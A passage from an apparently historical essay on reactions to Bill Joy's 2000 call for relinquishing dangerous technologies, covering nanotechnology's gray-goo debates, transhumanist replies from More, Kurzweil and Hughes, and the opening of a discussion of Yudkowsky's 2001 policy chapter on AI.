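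Joy called for restraint in the pursuit of knowledge, to avoid "the democratization of evil". An eyewitness found him extremely compelling but couldn't tell what form the restraint should take. Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, doubted the timetable. He said that software had not improved at the pace of Moore's law, and that thirty-year predictions always fail unless a strong theory supports them.

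Merkle argued in reply to Joy that researchers should find out whether nanotechnology favours attackers or defenders before anyone gave it up, and that this would take more research. Joy asked him whether biological weapons favour attackers or defenders, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. The eyewitness thought this answer was embarrassing, though several Slashdot readers thought it was honest. Joy then asked for a show of hands. About half the audience thought nanotechnology favoured offence, and about a third thought it favoured defence. Merkle asked who thought the question needed more study, and more than two thirds raised their hands, which means that many people must have voted more than once.

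Merkle won over the audience, but his proposal doesn't resolve Joy's worry that dangerous knowledge spreads once somebody has it. Studying how well a self-copying machine can attack means learning a good deal about how to build one. To rebut Merkle, Joy would have had to show that the study itself was too dangerous, and he doesn't seem to have tried.

*Hofstadter Symposium*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, describes the atmosphere of the debate as not "contentious at all" and reports that Koza gave Joy some support against Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil, though one attendee reported hearing several people call Joy "Kill Joy". In the Slashdot discussion, a reader also brought up Kaczynski, but in support of Joy. Responding to the idea that mutual deterrence would keep everyone safe, the reader asked whether the Unabomber had been rational when he sent his bombs, and what would have happened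 if he could have sent deadly nanomachines instead. Joy's second use of Kaczynski was also as an example of the kind of person to worry about, and it seems to have done Joy no harm with technical readers.

### The replies in print

The most substantial early reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) begins with the nuclear forecasts of the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a reactor in every home and "pessimists and luddites" predicted an apocalypse. In the next paragraph, Brown and Duguid assured readers that Joy was "no luddite" but an awe-inspiring technologist whom everyone should listen to.

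They applied the label to people who had worried about nuclear power, but exempted Joy because of what he had built. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) made a similar point in retrospect, writing that Joy was an architect of the information infrastructure, so nobody could dismiss him as a fringe voice or a Luddite. An exemption on these grounds doesn't help critics who lack comparable technical achievements.

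Brown and Duguid argued that Joy saw technology racing ahead but overlooked the governments, courts, social movements and markets that slow or redirect it. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours of reactors and non-proliferation treaties had slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but Monsanto had since suspended its research on sterile seeds, and the food industry was facing consumer boycotts. Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of taking one real step and treating all the later ones as trivial, which they likened to counting "1, 2, 3 … a million". Their best example was the step from replicating peptides to a robot species.

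They compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would end in starvation, and to H. G. Wells, who thought technology would crush society. They argued that both men helped prevent what they had predicted, because people acted on the warnings.

Brown and Duguid's reply is closer to Joy's position than its title suggests. If protest and regulation can nearly stop an industry, then the argument that relinquishment is infeasible is too pessimistic, and a loud public warning is sensible. Brown and Duguid thanked Joy for sounding the alarm. A later version of the reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), accepts that new technologies pose a profound challenge, particularly through self-replication, but objects that tunnel vision makes the threats look too large and the solutions too small.

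Their main example is weak, though. A nuclear power station is enormous, expensive and easy to picket, whereas Joy claimed that the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Their reason for calling worries about robots premature also no longer holds. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as it had ever been from the linguistic competence of a five-year-old.

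Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected relinquishment outright in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000). He thought it arrogant to think anyone can foresee where research will lead. Engineers built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, so that contractors could share expensive machines, but it succeeded because it let people share information. Radar began as a weapon of war and became a foundation of air travel. Dertouzos wrote that people can't agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance.

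He also attacked Joy's inference that fast hardware would lead to intelligence: "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." He thought researchers should carry on until something more than imagination pointed to danger, and should be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent".

Dertouzos did not call Joy a Luddite or an ally of Kaczynski. But if nobody can tell where research leads, as Dertouzos argued, then nobody can promise that it will be safe either. It is also unclear how people who can't foresee consequences would recognise an imminent danger in time to stop. Dertouzos closed with an appeal to faith and to awe before nature that some environmentalists would have endorsed.

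The libertarian writer Virginia Postrel was ruder. In *Joy, to the World*, she attributed the essay to Wired's genius for publicity and called Joy a "techno-celebrity". The subtitle describes his article as a "childish manifesto". Her opening complaint was about celebrity, and "manifesto" is the ordinary word for a document of this kind, though in 2000 it may also have reminded readers of Kaczynski.

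Newspapers prominently reported the essay's connection to the Unabomber, but most of the technologists who disagreed with Joy gave reasons that would have applied equally if he had never heard of Kaczynski. This counts against the idea that a call for relinquishment brought immediate disgrace. Scott McNealy, Joy's chief executive at Sun, said publicly that, given Joy's record of predicting the future, perhaps everyone should spend more time on the issues he had raised. But Joy was already a prominent technologist, and a graduate student reading the Post and the Times that March would have seen the Unabomber mentioned in both.

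### What Joy did next

For a while Joy acted as a spokesman for his cause. In October 2000, *Our Technological Future* (Dixon, 2000) described him as a "front man" calling for a wider public discussion. But he didn't start an organisation or a campaign, and the book that was to contain his solutions never appeared. He left Sun in 2003 and became a partner in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005.

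That October, Joy returned to the subject in a New York Times opinion article written with Kurzweil, who had opposed his broader proposal from the start. They condemned the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they thought amounted to publishing the design of a weapon. The two men could evidently agree on a request this narrow, which asked scientists to withhold one dangerous piece of information while the rest of virology went on.

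Joy said he withheld the second book because he wasn't satisfied with his solutions, which fits what he said at the time. He had no answer for Garreau in March 2000, and his audience at Stanford couldn't work out what he wanted either. Fear of being associated with Kaczynski explains little of the decision. Joy had quoted him in a national magazine, seen the quotation in the newspapers and kept his job and his reputation, so by the summer of 2000 he had already suffered most of whatever harm the association would do him.

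### Gray goo and the nanotechnologists

Joy's essay caused more trouble in nanotechnology than in computing. Early in 2000 the Clinton administration had unveiled the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme that began with $270 million and was spending $961 million a year by 2004. Its promoters promised "unprecedented control over the material world" in a brochure. A few months later Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned publicly that nanotechnology might reduce the living world to dust.

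The people closest to Drexler took the danger seriously and had begun to deal with it before Joy wrote his essay. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, and it published a revised version in June 2000. The central rule was that nobody should build an artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers were also advised to limit how far their devices could spread, make them traceable, and avoid designs that could evolve.

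In April 2000, weeks after the essay, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast runaway replicators could consume the biosphere. He estimated that a machine turning living matter into copies of itself would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram to break and remake chemical bonds, and that this energy would end up as heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he took as the threshold for quick detection, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would give off heat more quickly and be easier to detect. He concluded that a civilisation that kept watch would have time to respond, and he recommended satellite surveillance and research on defences.

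Freitas also called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments that build artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision. He exempted computer simulations. Freitas was an enthusiast who hoped that medical nanorobots would one day cure most diseases, and Foresight published his proposal, so proposing a ban wasn't taboo in this circle, at least if the ban left the rest of the field alone. The moratorium would also have required little sacrifice, because nobody was close to building such a machine.

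The scientists who received the federal money responded differently. Bennett and Sarewitz, science policy researchers at Arizona State University, describe two answers to Joy among the advocates of nanotechnology. Some said nobody could stop the advance of knowledge, so society would have to cope with the results. Others said self-replicating nanomachines were impossible, so there was nothing to worry about. Mikhail Roco, who directed the national initiative, and Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for co-discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckyballs, were known to be hostile to Drexler's ideas.

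Smalley and Drexler debated in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003 whether Drexler's proposed molecular building machines, which he called "assemblers", could work. Smalley objected that an assembler would need many tiny manipulators to control a reaction, that they wouldn't all fit in so small a space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such manipulators, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in every living cell. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make most of the materials an engineer would want. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by mechanically steering reactive molecules together. Neither man could cite a working assembler or an experiment that ruled one out.

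Smalley then turned to children's fears. He had spoken to several hundred schoolchildren near Houston and read their essays on nanotechnology, and he found many of the children deeply worried about self-replicating robots. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he hoped that other chemists would help show them that no such monster would ever exist. The New Atlantis granted that Drexler had been warning of the risks for years, but objected that a technology can't be dismissed for frightening children until somebody shows it to be unsound. Smalley could have replied that he had shown this one to be unsound. Still, his closing appeal conflated whether an assembler can work with whether children should hear about it.

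In the same week, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible. Chemists already knew how to bring about self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. Nanotechnology Now complained in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) that the act left out molecular manufacturing, Drexler's proposal, and so left both its potential benefits and its dangers unexamined. That summer, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig took up the theme in *Stamping Out Good Science* (2004), a Wired column on how politics threatened the field.

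In another clause of the act, however, legislators asked the National Research Council to consider whether the country needed standards or guidelines in areas including self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into the environment and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. They therefore don't seem to have been trying to keep gray goo out of public discussion altogether. Funding is a clearer sign of how the government regarded Drexler's proposal. Some years later, The New Atlantis reported that no federal nanotechnology funds had gone to it, not even for the exploratory experiments that the Research Council had recommended in 2006.

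Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, accused a "funding coalition" of narrowing the word "nanotechnology" to exclude his version of it, out of fear that public concern about dangers "might interfere with research funding". He was the injured party, and someone who has lost a scientific argument has an obvious interest in a political explanation, but other observers saw the same motive.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators, since fixed machinery in a desktop factory would be more efficient. They argued that nobody would make a runaway replicator by accident and that deliberate misuse deserved more attention. Drexler had already described factory-style systems in a technical book in 1992, long before Joy made gray goo famous, which is a reason to doubt that he was softening his message to regain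 respectability. His opinion of the term "gray goo" had changed, though. He told Nature that he wished he had never used it, and he had good reason to regret it, whatever its merits as a warning.

### Fear of the public's fear

In 2006 the Dutch philosopher of science Arie Rip named the experts' anxiety while studying the "folk theories" of people who work in nanotechnology. These are beliefs that rest on some experience and guide what people do, but that nobody has checked systematically. The abstract of Rip's *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* gives as its main example the belief that genetically modified food had reached an impasse and that nanotechnology must avoid the same fate.

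The physicist Richard Jones summarised Rip's paper *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* on his blog. According to Jones, Rip found a widespread belief that the public greets every new technology with "wow" and then turns to "yuck", but doubted that this had happened even with genetically modified crops. Rip also found that nanotechnologists projected onto the public a much greater fear than surveys had measured, which he called "nanophobia-phobia".

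His most telling example was the proposed film of Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. Twentieth Century Fox bought the rights, and people in nanotechnology widely feared that the film would set off a major backlash, but Fox never made it.

Other evidence supports Rip. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) describes scientists' "nightmare scenario", in which pressure groups urge the public to reject nanotechnology as Britain had rejected genetically modified crops. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* reports that some directors of nanotechnology centres feared that research on the field's social effects would itself provoke a backlash. Yet most of the public had no opinion of nanotechnology. McCray's *Let Us Prey* (2013) cites a 2006 survey in which 42 percent of Americans had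 never heard of it and another 27 percent knew just a little. A study discussed in the Foresight Institute's *Nanophobia phobia* found that a good part of the public expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

These surveys show that experts overestimated the existing alarm. They can't show how people would have reacted to an accident or a frightening film, and people who know nothing about a technology may change their minds about it quickly. The experts also had some reason for their fear. European consumers had turned against genetically modified food, and the ETC Group, an activist organisation that had helped to lead that fight, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanomaterials in 2003.

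In 2011 a small Mexican group called Individuals Tending Toward the Savage, which admired Kaczynski, attacked nanotechnology researchers with bombs and named gray goo among its reasons. IEEE Spectrum's *Hyperbolic reporting on nanotechnology in food wreaks havoc* put part of the blame on journalists who had confused Crichton's novel with Drexler's book. The article may be right about where the bombers found the idea, but they already wanted to destroy industrial civilisation and would probably have found another target without it.

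Nanophobia-phobia differs from fear of association. Roco and Smalley were in no danger of being called Luddites, but they feared that Luddites, or a public that had listened to them, would try to cut research funding. If they also wanted to distance themselves from anyone, it was from Drexler, whose assemblers sounded like science fiction. His case was still discouraging for other enthusiasts who might warn about their own technology, because he was accused of scaring children and the funding went elsewhere, even though he had never asked for nanotechnology to stop.

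### How much Joy had to do with it

Bennett and Sarewitz make the strongest case that the essay mattered. They counted 183 mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003, and they judge that Joy's article was perhaps as important a stimulus as the launch of the national initiative. They explain scientists' persistent attacks on the Drexler–Joy scenario this way: "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible." On their account, if uncontrollable replicators were possible, there would be a strong case for giving up some research, and most scientists couldn't accept that.

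If Bennett and Sarewitz are right, Joy's call for relinquishment had an effect he didn't intend, because scientists denied a danger to avoid discussing a halt. But Bennett and Sarewitz say they "can only speculate" about the motive, and the dates allow other readings. The initiative and the essay arrived within months of each other, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the jump in press coverage in 2000. Most of the later increase came by 2003, after Crichton's novel, and Physics World blamed the novel for that year's anxiety. The official interest in social consequences didn't begin with the essay either. The government copied it from several models, including the Human Genome Project and a 1999 report by a presidential committee on information technology that Joy had co-chaired. That interest was small, accounting for less than 0.4 percent of federal spending on nanotechnology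 over the first four years.

Scientific doubts about Drexler also predated the essay. A New York Times reviewer was sceptical of molecular manufacturing in 1986, when nobody needed to protect a nanotechnology budget. Smalley's objections may have been mistaken, but they were specific points about chemistry that a chemist could hold without thinking about Joy.

Money alone can explain much of the rest. Bennett and Sarewitz note that scientists were relabelling existing work as "nano" to take advantage of the new funds. By 2003 more than 23,000 scientific papers a year had the prefix in their titles, and very few of them can have concerned assemblers. The chemists and materials scientists who now made up the field would have wanted "nanotechnology" to mean what they did, and would have had little reason to share the budget with Drexler even if nobody had feared gray goo.

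## The transhumanist replies to Joy

Members of the Extropians mailing list couldn't easily dismiss Joy as a fantasist, because they had discussed nanotechnology and superhuman machines for years and most of them agreed with him that both were coming. They began discussing his essay on 13 March 2000, the day it went on sale. Max More, who ran the Extropy Institute, wrote a formal reply in May, and Kurzweil wrote another in October. The March posts show what transhumanists told one another before anyone had written for the public.

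### The Extropians list in March 2000

Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, was the first to mention the essay, and found it "very thoughtful" after expecting another "vapid" Wired article. That night Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, told the list that Joy sympathised with Kaczynski's ideas, if not his methods, and that the content was "pretty standard Luddite stuff". Clark was surprised only that it came from a co-founder of Sun. Mike Lorrey answered in one line that Joy must be in his dotage.

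The longer replies made little use of either comparison. Hal Finney, a programmer, quoted Clark's remarks about Luddites and Kaczynski and then ignored them. He objected that Joy hadn't discussed the dangers of a worldwide monitoring system, or the poor people who would suffer and die if a ban held back economic growth. He suggested that Joy, who was probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, try subsistence farming in Zaire before lecturing anyone about growth. He also admitted that the year 2000 computer bug had fooled him, and said it taught him that the odds of a disaster matter as well as the stakes.

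Finney cited comparative advantage to dispute Moravec's prediction that robots would squeeze humans out. Under this economic principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one does everything better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the secretary earns enough to live on. Robots could still price people out of matter and energy, as Moravec predicted, even if every trade benefited both sides.

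Robin Hanson called Joy's essay a sermon that wouldn't convince academics but might influence other people. He thought Joy's real fear was that descendants who gradually chose to become more robotic would no longer be human, and he compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who disinherits a grandson for being different. He was puzzled that people were shocked to agree with something Kaczynski had written. "Why must a person who does evil things be wrong about everything?" he asked. Hanson, then an assistant professor, signed the message with his university title, so he evidently didn't think the remark would hurt him. But the remark was safer to make because he rejected Joy's proposal in the same message.

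A few members sided partly with Joy. One who posted as Zero Powers shared his concern and disliked Kurzweil's odds of survival, which were roughly those of a coin toss between immortality with unlimited wealth and "global sterilization". Zero Powers wanted "a little more convincing" before voting to flip the coin, but first claimed to be as much in favour of far-out technology "as anybody on this list". This disclaimer, much like "I'm no Luddite, but", suggests that doubters felt they had to prove their loyalty. Zero Powers still expressed doubt frankly, and asked for more debate, not a ban. Ken Clements foresaw "trouble" from Joy's essay but welcomed the essay anyway, because Joy was telling the public that these technologies were real.

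When extropians discussed their own image, they worried about seeming too keen on technology. In 1996 Lyle Burkhead told the list that the public thought of them as would-be cyborgs who wanted to destroy the world. More replied that the public had no perception of them at all. In February 2001 Samantha Atkins complained that Joy was good at using the media, and that his appeal to fear would win more support than their own ideas unless they appealed to people's hopes just as strongly. An anonymous contributor from outside the list advised them to play on fear too, suggesting the slogan "Luddites = Death" and recommending that they make villains of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, whose masked activists burned laboratories. The contributor thought Joy was "probably not a good target, too media savvy". This one contributor, at least, saw "Luddite" as a word for transhumanists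 to use against others.

Members knew that outsiders could read these messages, as Smith did without subscribing. Joy and several well-known writers were also discussing the essay on a private Wired mailing list, according to More. Those messages would be better evidence of what people said in confidence.

### Max More's reply

More published his answer on 7 May as the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He praised Joy's courage but complained that Joy was "scaring a public already unreasonably afraid" of some technologies without having consulted the people who had studied these dangers for years. More hadn't read Joy very carefully, though. He wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had set off Joy's fears, but the conversation was between Kurzweil and Searle. He also claimed that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea that people would merge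 with their machines, but Joy had, and Hanson had quoted the passage to the list in March.

More's first argument was that relinquishment couldn't work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, medicine and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. A ban that only some people obeyed would disarm the responsible and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that those societies would have the best defences.

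That last step assumes that whoever leads in technology also leads in defence. Joy had denied this for anything that copies itself, and More didn't address his argument.

He conceded that nanotechnology and "runaway" AI were dangerous, far more so than genetic engineering, and wrote that transhumanists must keep working on the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence. But he thought that trying to prevent AI would be futile. He argued that people should instead absorb each advance into their bodies and organisations, so that humans and machines would never face each other as rivals. He took his slogan, "embrace and extend", from Microsoft's business strategy. The plan works only if people can absorb advances as fast as free-standing machines can use them. If they can't, speeding up progress widens the gap between humans and machines.

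More's second argument was that relinquishment is wrong. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity" and thought it unforgivable to hold back the technologies that might end them. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, which assumes that belief in God requires little sacrifice and may bring eternal life. In More's view, Joy had likewise assumed that relinquishment required little sacrifice, when it would allow every death that new medicine would have prevented.

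Many people would die during a delay, but reducing the risk of extinction would also save many. A little over 50 million people died each year around 2000. In a world of six billion, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 60 million lives on average. A year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by that much, even if the technologies would otherwise have abolished death at once, and without counting future generations. More's moral argument is strong only if relinquishment does almost nothing for safety. More believed this, and put relinquishment's chance of success at "practically zero".

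Drawing on Nietzsche, More also wrote that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it made survival more likely. He valued what the technology might make of people more than he valued safety, so it seems that he would have refused to press a secret button that ended the dangerous research everywhere. Neither the infeasibility argument nor a fear of being associated with Luddites can explain that refusal.

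More never called Joy a Luddite in this essay, and he didn't mention Kaczynski. He can't have missed the comparison, because he had quoted Clark's message when he replied to it in March. He wasn't trying to be gentle either, since he placed Joy in a procession of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats", called relinquishment a fantasy worthy of 1960s hippies, and hoped Joy would never become the Neville Chamberlain of technology. Perhaps he thought "Luddite" was a silly word for the chief scientist of Sun, or wanted to stay on speaking terms with Joy.

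On 18 May the institute sent a press release to the media, and More (2000) posted it to the list in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, apologizing for the format. The release opened by claiming that Joy "would have us give up our future" and named Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies. It left out More's admission that runaway AI was a danger and his view that survival wasn't enough. His warning that power would pass to "the destroyers" became a warning about "dangerous hands". These changes may mean little, since press releases have to be short, but if the institute was protecting its image, it was removing lines that made transhumanists sound reckless.

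In public, More gave largely the same reasons that Finney had given on the list, that a ban wouldn't work and that it would lead to deaths. No leading member admitted to wanting a halt, either in public or on the list. The list therefore gives little support to the idea that fear of association silenced these people, although anyone who did favour a halt had little reason to join. There is more evidence that they feared public alarm. More and Atkins both worried that frightened people would slow technology down, but this worry made them seek more publicity for their own side.

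### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, was much friendlier to Joy. He pointed out that he had helped alert Joy to the dangers and often defended Joy's forecasts against people who thought them impossible. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He disagreed with Joy about the remedy, but he thought the dispute was over the scale of relinquishment, and asked, "At what level are we to relinquish technology?"

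Kurzweil proposed a narrower relinquishment than Joy, who wanted to give up broad fields such as nanotechnology, or Kaczynski, who wanted to give up all technology. Under Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment, researchers would give up particular dangerous designs but continue working in the field as a whole. One example was the Foresight Institute's guideline against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a nanomachine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so one that escaped couldn't multiply. This safeguard isn't possible in ordinary biology, because living cells carry their instructions in their DNA.

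These examples all come from nanotechnology. Kurzweil agreed that intelligent robots might not stay friendly, but neither he nor Joy named an AI design that researchers should give up.

Kurzweil objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the outcome of a general trend towards smaller devices, pursued in many separate projects, so there was no central programme to cancel. He said a country or company that abandoned technological progress would be committing "economic suicide". He also argued that work on a banned technology would continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

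To show how hard it is to separate good technology from bad, Kurzweil quoted "one observer" who argued that modern technology is a single system in which progress in medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computer science. Kurzweil identified the observer as Kaczynski only after the quotation, as he had in his book. He agreed with Kaczynski that technology's benefits and dangers are entangled, but disagreed about which are greater.

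This quotation is a problem for Kurzweil's own proposal. Kaczynski argued that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good, which is what fine-grained relinquishment tries to do. Kurzweil has to assume that a whole field's dangers can't be separated from its benefits, but that dangerous designs within the field can be given up individually. That may be true of nanomachines, since a factory can do without free-roaming replicators, but he doesn't show that it is true in general.

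By then, newspapers had been linking Joy with the Unabomber for seven months, yet Kurzweil still quoted Kaczynski in a trade magazine and partly agreed with him. The version of Kurzweil's argument in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, condemns Kaczynski's "deplorable tactics" in the same words but omits the quotation, which had come between the points about nanotechnology's many projects and the danger of driving research underground. Kurzweil may have dropped it to suit a more academic readership, or an editor may have cut it for space.

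Kurzweil took the response to computer viruses as his model for defence. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. Programmers responded with what he called an "immune system", and he put the remaining damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks. Computer viruses seldom hurt anyone, so people are fairly relaxed about them, and he expected a stronger response to replicators that could kill.

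He gave no source for the figure, and an average over many small attacks is a poor guide to the worst one. Antivirus companies usually study a new virus after it has infected some machines, and owners can restore those machines from backups. An engineered plague might kill millions of people while researchers were still studying it. More alarm might bring faster research and better monitoring, but there would still be no way to restore the people who died.

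Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, and he acknowledged that protecting privacy would be one of the "profound challenges." When he later answered George Gilder and Richard Vigilante, who had attacked Joy's essay, he again defended Joy's sense of danger but rejected broad relinquishment.

### The influenza genome

In their 2005 article "Recipe for Destruction", Kurzweil and Joy argued against publishing the 1918 influenza genome and called for "international agreements by scientific organizations to limit such publications". Hughes (2007) quotes the passage in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*.

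This fit both Joy's idea of relinquishment and Kurzweil's idea of fine-grained relinquishment, so neither man had to abandon his earlier position to sign the article. They had agreed about the danger since 2000, and in this case they also agreed about how much to withhold. The article doesn't show that they would have agreed about a whole field, or about AI, where a single page that scientists shouldn't publish is harder to identify.

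Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, saw the article as an embarrassment for the movement's main argument, that restraint merely leaves people vulnerable to those who don't restrain themselves. That argument also supports publishing the influenza genome, so Rubin, a critic of transhumanism, concluded that it "proves too much" and that Kurzweil must have realised this. Kurzweil probably hadn't changed his mind, as he had accepted limited restraint five years earlier. But Rubin's broader point holds. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly failed, yet hardly anyone concludes that governments should put bomb designs on the web. A restriction can be worth having even if some people evade it, depending on how much good and harm it does.

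### Dissent within the movement

James Hughes, a transhumanist who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, called Joy's essay a "Luddite jeremiad", though he agreed with much of it. He thought the threats from engineered diseases, nanomachines and self-willed AI were real, and that even a small chance of apocalypse warranted dramatic action. But he thought bans "cannot and will not be implemented", because the same technologies could cure diseases and supply clean energy. A ban would also stop research on defences and leave people exposed to natural dangers such as new epidemics and asteroids.

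Hughes wanted global regulation instead of a ban. International agencies would inspect laboratories, review some research before publication and watch for rogue nanomachines. The agencies could punish violations with anything from economic sanctions to military force. He cited a proposal by the biologist George Church to fit every DNA synthesiser with an electronic locator and sell the machines only to approved laboratories. He admitted that there might be no facility to inspect for AI, so monitoring would have to extend across the world's information networks.

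This is close to the verification regime Joy had asked for, and Hughes conceded that it might sound as "quixotic" as abolition. He thought states would accept it more readily because they could keep the peaceful uses, as they do under the International Atomic Energy Agency. He mistakenly wrote that the Bush administration had withdrawn the United States from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The administration had rejected a proposed inspection protocol but stayed in the treaty.

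Hughes shared Joy's fears of an apocalypse and wanted powers that would have horrified most libertarians, including a world police force, yet he called Joy a Luddite for asking for a ban. Rubin noted that transhumanists often called people who wanted to restrict technology "Bioluddites", and he thought the name-calling obscured the real disagreement, which was about what technology is for. A young transhumanist who was thinking of proposing a halt would have expected to be called a Luddite. Hughes himself gave detailed reasons for not proposing one, and nothing in his paper suggests that he wanted one.

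Joy wasn't an outcast in these circles. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) thanked him, Hughes and others for "pleasant and useful discussions" of the book's subject. Thanking him didn't mean endorsing relinquishment, but if the editors had feared the association, they could easily have left his name out.

A year later, a transhumanist journal published a defence of the neo-Luddites against Kurzweil. Kurzweil had asked who would want to return to the short, disease-filled lives of a few centuries ago, and Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, accused him of attacking a position nobody held. Glendinning had written in her manifesto that neo-Luddites were not against technology, and Joy had denied being a Luddite. Even Kaczynski approved of small-scale tools that a community could use without outside help. Verdoux set out Kaczynski's views calmly,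 without suggesting that a transhumanist had to avoid them.

Verdoux also attacked the belief in progress that most transhumanists shared. He argued that people often credit technology with solving problems it created. If engineers invent nanomachines that could devour the living world, and then invent other nanomachines to police them, people end up about as safe as before, at much greater expense. He also cited anthropologists who found that human health declined after the invention of farming and, for most people, didn't recover until the twentieth century.

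Verdoux's evidence that the risk of extinction is rising is weaker. Bostrom had listed 23 categories of existential risk, and Verdoux counted only one or two before 1945. But a list can grow because people have thought harder about the subject, and four of Bostrom's categories were catch-alls for something unforeseen. Verdoux also compared two estimates of the risk, but they are guesses that cover very different periods and don't establish a trend. John Leslie's figure of 30 percent, which Joy had quoted without a time span, was for the next 500 years, while the astronomer Martin Rees gave roughly even odds for a single century.

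Verdoux still rejected relinquishment. The knowledge and equipment for genetic engineering were already widespread, so a ban would drive the work underground, into the hands of amateurs. A return to hunting and gathering, which some radical opponents of civilisation wanted, would cause mass starvation. Developing the technologies would raise the risk of annihilation, but he judged that the alternatives would raise it more, a position he called "rational capitulationism".

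Verdoux's case helps to separate the explanations. He didn't think technology had made life better overall, so a rosy view of its benefits can't account for his conclusion, and he was so open about Kaczynski that fear of association is an unlikely explanation too. His main reason was that a halt would fail. His one hope for the technology itself was that people with enhanced minds would handle its dangers better, which concerned survival rather than More's higher purposes.

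### The proactionary principle

In 2004 More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle, under which regulators may restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. Under his principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should count the drawbacks of the restriction, including lost benefits, as fully as the harms it might prevent. The principle also gives great weight to people's freedom to innovate.

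The precautionary principle was popular with environmentalists and European governments long before Joy wrote, and More had reason to oppose it without him. But More's 2000 reply to Joy already contained the central idea of the new principle. He had accused Joy of dwelling on the dangers of the technologies while neglecting what they could do about cancer, heart disease and ageing. The new principle turned that complaint into a general rule, which More applied to restrictions of every kind, including modest ones that nobody would have associated with Kaczynski.

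## Relinquishment in early AI risk papers, 2001 to 2014

Max More had warned in 2000 that a ban would disarm responsible people and leave dangerous technologies to everyone else, but he and Kurzweil took most of their examples from nanotechnology and medicine. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI in 2001. He was 21 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which then intended to build a superhuman AI itself.

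### The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has about 200 pages on designing an AI that would stay benevolent, followed by a short chapter on policy. In that chapter, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and a third policy, "selective support", with a plus.

Before judging the policies, Yudkowsky compared the progress of AI with that of computers. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, because brute force can make up for a lack of understanding, but they don't make it easier to build a Friendly one. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line that starts far above human ability and sinks as computers improve. AI arrives when the line reaches the ablest research group. If that happens early, only brilliant people can build AI, and he thought they were the most likely to handle Friendliness well.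 If it happens later, any good hacker may be able to do it, and eventually someone may do it by accident. A policy that slows AI research but not chip making therefore makes things worse.

This argument is stronger than More's because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. But it assumes that people learn little about Friendliness while they wait. Yudkowsky expected a ban to cripple Friendliness research too, which would be true of a ban on all AI work but not of one that exempted safety work.

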